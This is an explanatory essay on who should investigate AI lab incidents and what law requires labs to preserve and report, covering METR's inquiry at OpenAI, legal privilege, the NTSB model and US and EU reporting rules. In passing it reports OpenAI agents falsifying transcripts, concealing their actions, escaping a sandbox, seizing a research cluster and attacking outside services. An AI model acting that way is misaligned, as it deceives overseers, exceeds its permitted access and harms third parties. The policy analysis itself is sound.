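METR could have traced posts from the transcripts to the board using data it already held. Most other checks required more from OpenAI, such as another set of files, a researcher's time or permission to publish the result. What investigators can establish therefore depends partly on who appointed them and the conditions they accepted in return for access.

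### Four kinds of independence

An investigator who works for another organisation isn't necessarily independent of the lab. Independence of appointment means no implicated party chose the investigator or can dismiss them. Independence of access means they can obtain evidence that no implicated party has selected. Independence of analysis means they can use their own methods and reach their own conclusions, and independence of publication means they can decide what to publish.

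An investigator can be independent in one way but not in others. A regulator with a subpoena may lack the staff to analyse a million board entries and end up relying on the lab's explanation of them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator could meet that standard and still receive only records the company has selected.

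The table compares five possible leaders. Actual terms vary, especially for invited evaluators.

| Who leads | Who appoints them | Who controls their access | Who reaches the conclusions | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Management | Management | Staff who answer to management | Management |
| Outside counsel with a forensic firm | Management or the board | The client | The lawyers and forensic analysts | The client |
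| Board committee | The board | The committee, though it relies on the lab's staff | The committee, usually on a law firm's advice | The board |
| Invited evaluator | The lab | The lab, by agreement | The evaluator | The evaluator, often subject to the lab's redactions |
| Public body with legal powers | The law | The body, which can compel evidence | The body | The body, within legal limits |

An internal team is the fastest and knows the systems best, so it suits most incidents, but it is a bad choice when the suspect is someone its members report to. Outside counsel and a forensic firm have experience with evidence, but they owe their duties to the client rather than to the public. A board committee can order executives to cooperate and can dismiss them, although its members may have close ties to the chief executive. Invited evaluators may understand AI models better than anyone else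 outside the labs, but they can't compel anyone to cooperate.

Public bodies can investigate. The 15 attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August have the power to do so, but their job is to enforce the law, and an alarming incident may not be illegal.

A lab should decide in advance who will lead an investigation depending on who is suspected, because choosing afterwards looks like an attempt to steer the result. If the suspect is an engineer, an internal team working from a custodian's copies of the evidence may be enough. If the suspect is the chief executive, a board committee should lead, with a law firm that management did not choose. If the board is implicated too, a public body is the only remaining option.

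### What legal privilege protects

Lawyers often lead sensitive investigations because of privilege. In the United States, attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications in which a client seeks legal advice. A related rule, work-product protection, covers material that lawyers and the experts they hire prepare because they expect litigation. An opponent in court normally can't obtain either, so a company can find out how serious a problem is, and employees can speak frankly to its lawyers, without producing material for the other side to use.

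In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied attorney-client privilege to employees' conversations with their company's lawyers, but held that the privilege does not cover the underlying facts. A lab can't shield a transcript from a subpoena by emailing it to a lawyer, but it may be able to shield the lawyer's notes on what the transcript means and what an engineer said about it.

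The privilege belongs to the lab. An engineer who admits a mistake to the lab's lawyer can't stop the lab from passing the admission to prosecutors, and usually can't make the lab release it when that would help the engineer. Lawyers are supposed to explain this before an interview.

Privilege can hide the parts of an investigation that matter most in a misconduct case: who said they knew, where witnesses disagreed, and how the investigators assessed the testimony. A lab could announce a favourable conclusion and withhold all of this. Publishing details can also waive the privilege, so lawyers may advise even a lab with nothing to hide to publish very little.

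Courts limit when a company can withhold an investigation report from people who sue it. After a 2019 data breach at Capital One, the bank's law firm brought in the security company Mandiant, and customers who sued asked for Mandiant's report. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to produce it. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for much the same work, and it had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant, which made the report look like an ordinary business document. Target had run two investigations of its own breach, one for ordinary business purposes and one to inform its lawyers, and in 2015 a court let it withhold most of the material from the second.

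Two tracks would suit an AI lab as well. One would hold the preserved records, the custody record and a factual timeline, prepared on the assumption that outsiders will read them. The other would hold legal advice. A lab could abuse this arrangement by sending every awkward question to the privileged track, so it should commit to what the factual track will cover before anyone knows the answers.

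### METR's terms at OpenAI

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an inquiry by METR and Redwood limited to seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they in internal use, under test or intended for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the main steps, and in what order?
4. What was the agents' reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did agents take active steps to conceal what they did?
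6. Did they collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the design of ExploitGym contribute?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question. The others resemble questions in a plan for such investigations that METR had published the day before. They do not cover three topics from that plan: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. The parties also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

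All seven questions are about the agents and their test, not about what any employee knew or decided, so no answer could have implicated or cleared the staff.

METR took no payment but accepted free API credits. Its investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems, but they spoke with nine researchers in some depth. The original plan was for two days on site, but METR returned twice, each time after a draft report. The first draft questioned how OpenAI had put the datasets together, and the second noted that they were incomplete. The investigators' best way to get missing information seems to have been to record that it was missing in a report that would become public.

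METR could describe the general scope and terms of the inquiry, and OpenAI could redact anything else that was not public. METR's private report to OpenAI had over 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' chain of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some figures and some background on how the main model had been trained and used. In return, METR could tell readers whether the redactions mattered, and it stated that none of the unmarked redactions had removed information important to its conclusions. When an investigator has this right, a lab can't easily withhold an important fact without readers learning that something is missing.

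Critics say that no other industry would call this arrangement independent, and that OpenAI got the credit for an outside investigation without the exposure. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, which excluded the days when agents took over its own research cluster, the part many would consider most alarming. OpenAI could also redact the report, and METR's access to the next incident depends on OpenAI's goodwill.

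METR had raised the problem of incentives in its report. Its investigators knew that a bad experience for OpenAI could discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and they acknowledge that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI's feedback. They stand by their substantive claims, consider it very valuable to bring in outside researchers early, and describe OpenAI's staff as forthcoming.

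That admission supports much of the critics' case, since readers can't tell which sentences would have been sharper. But the report was still unflattering, and it came out 36 days after OpenAI disclosed its role. An investigator with stronger powers might have taken a year. I think the critics are right about the label insofar as one word can't convey that METR had real independence in its analysis, partial independence in publication and little in access.

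### Why a lab's own evidence cannot fully clear it

The critics' objection rests on an argument that applies to any inquiry run on a lab's terms:

1. Findings depend on the evidence that investigators receive.
2. The lab selects that evidence.
3. The lab has a stake in the result.
4. So the inquiry can incriminate the lab but cannot fully clear it.

A lab has little reason to hand over damaging records unless they are genuine. Investigators would expect harmless records from an innocent lab, but also from a guilty one that left out the damaging ones.

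The first premise is mostly true, but investigators sometimes have evidence from other sources. For example, Hugging Face's timeline came from its own systems. Investigators can also find gaps in the evidence they receive, as METR did when it traced board messages to missing transcripts.

How far the second premise holds depends on the terms of the investigation. A simple rule determined METR's last batch of transcripts, which left OpenAI less room to choose than its earlier search had. A lab has even less room if investigators write the rule and watch it run. But a lab also selects by setting the questions and dates the investigation covers, and investigators can't answer a question outside that scope however much data they receive.

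Labs have a stake in the result, though it doesn't always favour concealment. A lab needs to know why its models misbehaved, and it will look far worse if it hides something that a victim or a regulator later uncovers. Interests also differ among a lab's employees. The researchers who assembled METR's data may have wanted a full account more than the people who approved the restart on 7 July did.

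An example with invented numbers shows how much the terms matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that managers hid a warning. If they did, investigators with open access would discover it 80% of the time, but only 30% of the time if the lab chose which records they saw. Under either arrangement, they would wrongly report a cover-up in 1% of the cases where managers hid nothing.

| Terms | Chance of a cover-up if investigators find nothing | Chance of a cover-up if they report one |
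|---|---|---|
| Lab chooses the records | 15% | 88% |
| Open access | 5% | 95% |

An adverse finding is strong evidence whether investigators work on the lab's terms or with open access. A clean result on the lab's terms barely moves the estimate from 20%. Even with open access, some doubt remains, so no inquiry can fully clear its subject, and it is more useful to ask how much doubt each one leaves.

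Damaging evidence is credible when it damages the people who supplied it. Managers may be protecting themselves when they supply records that implicate a junior engineer or attribute a human decision to a model. A finding based on such records deserves as much suspicion as one that clears the managers.

### METR's later work at Anthropic

Anthropic offered METR better terms for an inquiry into Anthropic's own four incidents. It agreed to provide transcripts from outside the incident period and to let employees share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. METR's October and November assessments of Anthropic show how the company handles publication, but they deal with other subjects, so they don't show what these terms produced.

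Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any of it, but did neither. On 15 October, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a METR team. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team has six members, with company hardware and desks, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

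METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) three weeks later. METR had seen extensive private data and could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could speed up other developers. METR listed what it could and couldn't discuss, and added that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. Deeper access let METR see more of the evidence, but the redactions made its conclusions harder for readers to check.

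METR used its freedom to disagree in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day. It accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Ajeya Cotra was one of METR's investigators at OpenAI. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, so the public has to trust somebody's judgement when a verdict is based on private evidence. By contrast, an auditor can verify a company's accounts because there are settled rules for keeping them. Cotra's argument applies less to incidents, where many questions are plain matters of fact, such as whether an agent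 deleted a file, but it applies fully to questions about why a model acted as it did.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. He also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. He points out that accounting rules would generally treat an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit as conflicted. METR could deal with the social ties by keeping staff who have them off the relevant cases. Revocable access is harder to fix, though a contract could help by requiring the lab to give notice and get its board's approval before withdrawing access, and to let the evaluator publish the reasons it received.

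### The NTSB's powers and party system

The NTSB can investigate US aviation accidents without an invitation. It is a federal agency separate from the FAA, which regulates airlines. It can enter an accident site, take charge of the wreckage, inspect records and subpoena documents and witnesses. It publishes its own findings on the probable cause. It can't fine anyone or change a rule, and US law bars its reports from use in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies one less reason to fight its conclusions.

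The NTSB has only about 400 staff and can't know every aircraft as well as its manufacturer does, so it uses a party system. It names organisations that can contribute technical knowledge, such as the manufacturer, the airline and the unions, as parties to the investigation. Their specialists join working groups led by NTSB staff, help establish the facts, and can propose findings, but they don't write the analysis or vote on the cause. Lawyers and insurers can't represent a party.

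This is close to the arrangement described earlier for consulting an engineer without giving them control of the evidence. The parties also check one another, since a manufacturer and an airline each have a motive to notice when the other misrepresents the facts. An inquiry into the July attack could have used Hugging Face in the same way. However, the people who explain the aircraft may work for the company that will pay if it was at fault. A RAND study published in 2000 identified this conflict of interest and recommended that the NTSB use more outside experts.

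The NTSB can punish a party that misuses its position. In June 2024, Boeing gave journalists unpublished information about the Flight 1282 investigation. In response, the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to further investigative information and barred it from questioning witnesses at the upcoming hearing, but still required it to appear.

A subpoena can only obtain records that still exist. In the same case, investigators wanted to know who had removed and refitted the door panel at Boeing's factory in September 2023, but Boeing could find no record of the work, and its security system had recorded over the video. An AI safety board with legal powers would therefore still depend on locked storage and outside copies, like any other investigator.

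The NTSB's job is to explain accidents, but if the Attorney General decides that a crash may have been an intentional crime, the FBI takes the lead. An AI equivalent would need a similar rule for handing over cases of possible criminal misconduct, because employees who speak openly to a safety investigator may not do so once a prosecutor is involved.

### The 2026 proposals

Most proposals that labs made in 2026 borrow from banking rather than aviation. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for every frontier company to give embedded evaluators lasting, employee-like access so they could check safety commitments and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman made a similar public commitment for OpenAI on 12 September. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later that month pledged to work with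 external auditors or evaluators.

Some critics of the July inquiry want the NTSB model instead. A neutral body would have full access and control its own report, and the law would require labs to submit to an investigation after any incident above a set severity.

Embedded evaluators have one advantage over a board that arrives after an incident: they could check beforehand that logs are complete and locked, and they would know whom to ask on the first day. But they are there by agreement, whereas bank supervisors act under laws that a bank can't cancel. The two proposals fit together reasonably well, since embedded staff could secure the evidence and a public body could take over when the lab's leaders are implicated or when the lab tries to end the arrangement.

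### The WilmerHale review of Sam Altman's removal

In November 2023, OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, stating that he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days. Two directors of the new board, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, then oversaw an investigation of him by the law firm WilmerHale.

OpenAI announced the results in March 2024. WilmerHale had examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that trust between the old board and Altman had broken down, and that concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not caused the removal. It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board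 expressed confidence in Altman and returned him to the board.

The review looks strong on access, but its appointment was weaker. Taylor and Summers had not taken part in the removal, but they joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and a damning result would have reopened that deal. The review was weakest on publication. OpenAI released only a summary, so the public can't see which statements the old board had thought misleading or what WilmerHale concluded about each.

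The wording of the central finding also matters, because conduct can fall well short of what a board expects and still not "mandate" dismissal. If an executive is suspected of burying a safety finding, a committee should first ask what the executive knew, on what date, and what they told the board. It should choose directors who had no part in hiring or reinstating the executive, and it should promise in the law firm's engagement letter to publish the answers, with stated exceptions for personal and security details.

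### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

When the suspects are ordinary employees, the danger is often the reverse, because the lab has much more power than they do and may have its own reasons to find fault. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

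OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident, and it had not disclosed its specific reasons.

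The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that staff were working out policies for the investigation as it went along and that Korbak made every effort to follow them. Balesni had been discussing limits on hard-to-monitor models with people at other companies. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed.

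Wang's case concerns an executive's email. She says she had access to it for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it. By her account, she later opened a sensitive message by accident because her inbox and the executive's appeared as one, and she told the executive within minutes. The three also deny leaking to The Information, a news site, and say that nobody at OpenAI ever asked them about a rumoured allegation involving a board-level memo.

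Outsiders cannot tell from the public evidence which account is right. The accounts may even be partly compatible, since OpenAI could have found real breaches of a written policy whose limits were unclear to people dealing with an unprecedented inquiry. Much of the dispute should be easy to settle from records, which could clear a person as well as implicate them. Wang's request to IT would have a date, and the mail server may show when she opened the message. METR should have its own copies of what Korbak sent, which can be compared with the policy in force that day.

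The dismissals came more than a month after METR's report, so they could not have affected its findings, but they could affect the next inquiry. Korbak and colleagues write that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, an employee questioned by an outside investigator may well think of what happened to Korbak before answering.

### Fairness to the accused and to whistleblowers

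A fair process also produces better evidence, because an accused person often knows about a record that would explain the suspicious entry. Several safeguards follow from the cases above:

- **Written allegations.** The lab should state which rule the person is supposed to have broken and on what date, and let them answer before it decides. If secrecy is necessary while investigators copy evidence, the answer can wait until that is done.
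- **Access to helpful records.** An employee who has lost their accounts can't retrieve the email that clears them. They should be able to ask the custodian to preserve and search for specific items.
- **Suspension first.** Paid leave without system access protects the evidence as well as dismissal does, and the lab can reverse it.
- **More than an account name.** Investigators need a second source before they blame an engineer for actions logged under the engineer's account.
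- **Separate advice.** Since the lab's lawyers represent the lab, an employee at risk of dismissal should have time to find a lawyer of their own.

Before an outside inquiry starts, the lab should put in writing what its staff may tell the investigators, what is off limits (model weights, say), and who will answer borderline questions the same day. Anthropic's agreement with METR, which lets employees share confidential information, partly does this. The lab should not punish an employee who follows the written rules in good faith, even if it later wishes they had said less.

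Whistleblowers and investigators' contacts still have to follow the rules, and the lab needs to be able to act if one of them has leaked trade secrets. But the managers whose work the inquiry examined should not decide whether to act. A board committee or an outside lawyer could review the evidence before any dismissal takes effect, and the lab could tell the outside investigators that it has removed their contact, so that they can ask why.

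Whistleblowers also need a reporting channel that their managers can't see. An internal hotline is of little use when the report concerns an executive who receives the hotline's weekly summary or an administrator who can read its inbox. The evidence custodian could hold such reports in the same locked store as other evidence and keep the reporter's name in a separate file that opens only with the approval of two key holders outside management. This would also give the reporter a dated record of the warning, so the lab could not later deny having received it.

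## Legal duties to keep evidence and to delete data

The law directly requires few of the safeguards described so far. It may, however, require a lab to report an incident, keep routine logs, preserve evidence once a legal dispute is foreseeable, and let an investigator see that evidence. These duties are separate, so a lab can meet one while breaking the rest.

Suppose that in 2028 a Californian lab supplies a new agent to run safety equipment on a European electricity grid. On 1 March the agent ignores an order to stop and switches on a power line, injuring a technician.

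| Duty | When it applies | What the lab does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the incident | When an incident meets the legal definition | On 10 March it sends California the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a two-sentence description | Met |
| Keep routine logs | All the time | It had set the agent's logs to expire after 30 days, although EU law requires six months | Broken |
| Preserve evidence | Once a legal dispute is foreseeable | It receives a letter from the technician's lawyer on 12 March but leaves automatic deletion on, and the transcript expires on 31 March | Broken |
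| Give an investigator access | When someone with the legal power requests it | A regulator demands the surviving logs, and the lab sends a summary | Broken |

The report to California would be truthful and on time, but outsiders would have little left to check it against.

### When US law requires a company to preserve evidence

In the US, an AI lab's duty to preserve transcripts comes mainly from court decisions. Securities brokers must keep listed records for fixed periods, but no general statute requires the same of AI labs' transcripts. A company must keep relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, an employment case, a federal court explained in 2003 and 2004 that a company must then suspend routine deletion of electronic records, issue a legal hold, and check that staff follow it.

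This duty can begin too late to help a safety investigation. OpenAI's rebuild cleared the agents' message board on 6 July. Its published account doesn't suggest that it knew of any outside victim then, so it probably had no reason to expect a lawsuit. It almost certainly had a reason by 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face's credentials in the agents' files, and the letter from 15 attorneys general on 4 August removed any remaining doubt. Preservation law would therefore probably not have protected the messages from May and June.

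A lab's attempt to keep its investigation confidential may also establish when its duty to preserve evidence began. If the lab claims work-product protection for a memo dated 1 July, it is stating that it already expected litigation by then, so it will struggle to argue that it had no reason to preserve evidence until August.

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what a federal court may do when a party to a lawsuit loses electronic evidence. The court works through these questions:

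1. Should the party have preserved the information because it expected litigation or was already in it?
2. Did the party lose it by failing to take reasonable steps?
3. Is it impossible to restore the information or replace it from another source?
4. If all three answers are yes, did the loss harm the other side's case? The court may then order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as letting the other side present evidence about the loss.
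5. Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the information? Only then may the court presume that the information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or decide the whole case against the party.

Even gross carelessness is not enough for the penalties in the last step. A lab that lets transcripts expire through neglect may face a fairly mild remedy, and intent is hard to prove when the evidence of it may also be gone. Duplicate records help a lab on the third question, because the rule doesn't apply if a message missing from the agents' board survives in a transcript.

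Google's handling of staff chats shows the risk to labs of leaving preservation to the people involved. Some of its internal messages were deleted after 24 hours unless an employee turned on chat history. While it faced antitrust claims over its app store, Google let employees under a legal hold decide which conversations to save. In 2023 a federal judge found that Google had failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the chats and had intended to deprive the other side of evidence. The judge later told the jury in Epic Games's case that it could infer the lost chats were unfavourable to Google.

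Courts have not settled how the rule applies when an AI agent deletes the evidence. The official notes to Rule 37(e) excuse losses that occur despite reasonable steps, such as those from a flood or a malware attack, but allow a court to consider how much the party knew about the risk and what it did to guard against it. A lab that knew its agents had administrator rights over a log server would have difficulty calling the loss of those logs an accident. It is much less clear whether a court would treat an agent's deliberate concealment as intentional on the lab's part.

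Destroying records can also be a crime. Under 18 U.S.C. 1519, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, anyone who knowingly destroys, alters, conceals or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison. The investigation need not have started, because the law also covers acts "in relation to or contemplation of" a federal matter. An engineer who edits a log to obstruct a possible FBI investigation could therefore be guilty even if the FBI does not yet know about the incident.

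The statute does not make ordinary scheduled deletion a crime unless there is intent to obstruct. It may not cover an executive who deletes a safety finding only to avoid embarrassment or to defeat a private lawsuit, because the executive has no federal matter in mind. The statute applies only to people and companies, so prosecutors could not charge an AI agent that falsified its own transcript, though they could charge someone who instructed it to.

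Prosecutors used a related obstruction law against Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief. He concealed a 2016 data breach while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company's security, and had the hackers sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. A jury convicted him in 2022, and he received three years' probation.

### State reporting laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In March 2026, New York replaced the act's original text with a version much closer to California's law.

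| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that developers must report | Unauthorised access to model weights, or loss of control of a model, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain deception by a model against its developer | The same |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe so |
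| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Contents of the report | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use | The same |
| Updating the report | Optional | Optional |
| Records | Unredacted versions of published documents, for five years | The same |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required |
| Whistleblowers | Specific protections and, at large developers, an anonymous internal channel | No section of its own |

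Illinois's SB 315 also requires the largest developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to report incidents to the state and publish safety frameworks. Unlike the other two, it also requires an annual independent audit. New York's original text would have required a similar audit and made developers keep documentation of their safety protocols for five years, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

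New York's deadline is shorter than California's and better designed. The 72 hours start when a lab formally decides that an incident has occurred or when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has, whichever comes first, so it cannot delay the report by putting off the decision. But a report filed that early will often be wrong or incomplete, and neither state requires the lab to correct it.

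The definition of an incident is a bigger limitation. Three of the four kinds in the table require physical harm or catastrophic damage. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The July attack did neither. California officials said it fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

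The fourth kind, deception, comes closest to what OpenAI's agents did. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 53 excludes such deception only during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This is narrower than the account in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which says that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not falsified transcripts or an escape from the test. OpenAI could still have argued that the deception didn't materially increase catastrophic risk, a judgement the law leaves largely to the developer.

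The whistleblower protections are the strongest part of California's law for investigating senior staff. A large developer must give its directors and officers a quarterly summary of internal reports, but must not give it to any director or officer accused in a report. The special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A storage engineer who noticed that someone had shortened a retention period might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

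### LaRoche's forensic gap

LaRoche (2026) argues in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. The reporting section of California's SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, does not require developers to find the cause of an incident or save the logs. Neither does the equivalent section of New York's RAISE Act, in the text published by the New York State Senate.

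The five-year record rule does little to fill the gap. If a lab redacts a paragraph in a published safety report, it must keep the original paragraph for five years, but the transcript of the incident that the paragraph describes could expire after 30 days.

LaRoche's argument needs two qualifications. First, the general duty to preserve evidence still applies once a lab expects litigation, and state attorneys general can use their ordinary powers to demand records. Second, the RAISE Act requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for identifying and responding to critical safety incidents. A developer that violates its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. So if a lab promised in its framework to lock the relevant transcripts within an hour of an alert, New York could enforce that promise. But the act doesn't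 require the promise, and a lab worried about penalties has a reason to leave it out.

Illinois's annual audit could reveal, before an incident, that logs expire too soon or that engineers can delete them. But the next audit may come many months after an incident, when much of the volatile evidence has gone.

LawAI, a research organisation that studies AI law, recommends amending SB 53 to require developers to preserve evidence of an incident for five years and to report a model's escape from its controls even if no one is hurt. The reporting requirement would also help preserve evidence, because a lab is more likely to save records of an event that it knows it must explain.

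### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident and then investigate it without delay. The investigation must include a risk assessment and corrective action. Article 73(6) forbids the provider from altering the system during the investigation in a way that may affect later evaluation of the causes, unless it has first informed the authorities.

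A provider could break this rule by retraining a faulty model to see whether the fault disappears, then overwriting the original weights. It could comply by telling the authorities before it started, since the rule doesn't require it to get permission or take a snapshot. The wording leaves some doubt about urgent repairs. The article treats corrective action as part of the investigation, so a rebuild that destroys evidence is probably covered, but a provider might argue that it was restoring a service rather than investigating.

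High-risk systems include those used in hiring, credit scoring, policing and the safety of critical infrastructure, as well as safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed the main high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Article 73 depends on those rules to determine which systems are high-risk, so it will have little effect before those dates. Even afterwards, it won't usually cover a research model that a lab is testing on its own servers. Article 73 would not have stopped OpenAI from rebuilding Artifactory.

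### Separate EU duties for general-purpose models

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. Article 55(1)(c) requires these providers to "keep track of, document, and report" relevant information about serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. This is stronger than the US state laws because it requires documentation. But a provider could document an incident without preserving the raw evidence, and the article has no equivalent of the restriction in Article 73(6).

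The definition of a serious incident is also a problem. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that legislators wrote it for AI systems with a particular use and later applied it to models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits the Hugging Face attack, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects.

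The Commission's guidelines and the EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, fill this gap by counting serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. LawAI reads both as covering attacks by a model as well as on one. That reading makes sense, since the guidelines mention "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. But neither document binds a court.

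The Code is also more specific about records than the Act. Signatories agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, to send updates while it remains unresolved, and to keep the documentation for at least five years. They should gather information that includes the chain of events and, as far as possible, the root cause. A lab can't easily produce a credible root-cause analysis after deleting the transcripts, so the Code indirectly gives labs a reason to keep them.

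A model that a lab uses only internally may fall outside the Act, which applies to models on the EU market. OpenAI's internal research model drove most of the July attack, but some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July. LawAI considers Sol's involvement a more natural trigger for the EU duty, and argues that a report about Sol would have to include the internal model. The duty would have been much less certain if every agent had run on the internal model.

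OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face attack. According to LawAI, it did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software package store, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. GovAI says the EU's reporting rules don't require an independent external investigation. However, the AI Office can request documents from a provider and evaluate a model itself, so it has more power to check a report than California's emergency office has under SB 53.

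### When privacy law requires deletion

Privacy law, by contrast, can require companies to delete data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, and often lets people demand that a company erase their data. It makes exceptions for data that a company needs to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim. California's privacy law also has exceptions for legal obligations and for security.

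These exceptions let a lab keep the records of a particular incident, but they are a poor basis for keeping every conversation in case a dispute arises. EU law doesn't automatically treat a foreign court order, such as one from the US, as a legal obligation, so a lab that keeps Europeans' data to comply with such an order may have to show that the data are necessary for a legal claim.

When a lab places a hold, it can reduce the conflict by writing down which records the hold covers, why they matter and when someone will review the hold. Without such a note, the lab may be unable to explain to a privacy regulator why it kept those records, or to a court why it deleted others.

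### The New York Times order of 2025

In a lawsuit against OpenAI, a court resolved this conflict in favour of preservation. The New York Times sued the company for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar claims. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence of how often it reproduced their articles. They also suspected that people who used it to get round a paywall were more likely to delete the conversation.

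OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, but on 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order applied even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. It covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, along with most use of the API, which lets other companies' software call the models. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero-data-retention agreements, under which OpenAI does not store their inputs and outputs.

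OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users and covered a huge number of people with no connection to the case. Some users asked to intervene, but the judge refused. OpenAI said it kept the data in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could access. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

OpenAI's general duty to save logs lasted about four and a half months. In October, Judge Wang approved an agreement that ended it as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue saving logs from accounts the publishers had flagged.

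The parties then disputed access to the conversations. The publishers had wanted 120 million, and OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI later proposed to run searches on the sample and hand over only the matches, saying that more than 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant to the case. Judge Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and Judge Stein upheld that decision in January 2026. Conversations without the publishers' text were also relevant, because they could support OpenAI's defence that it had made fair use of the articles.

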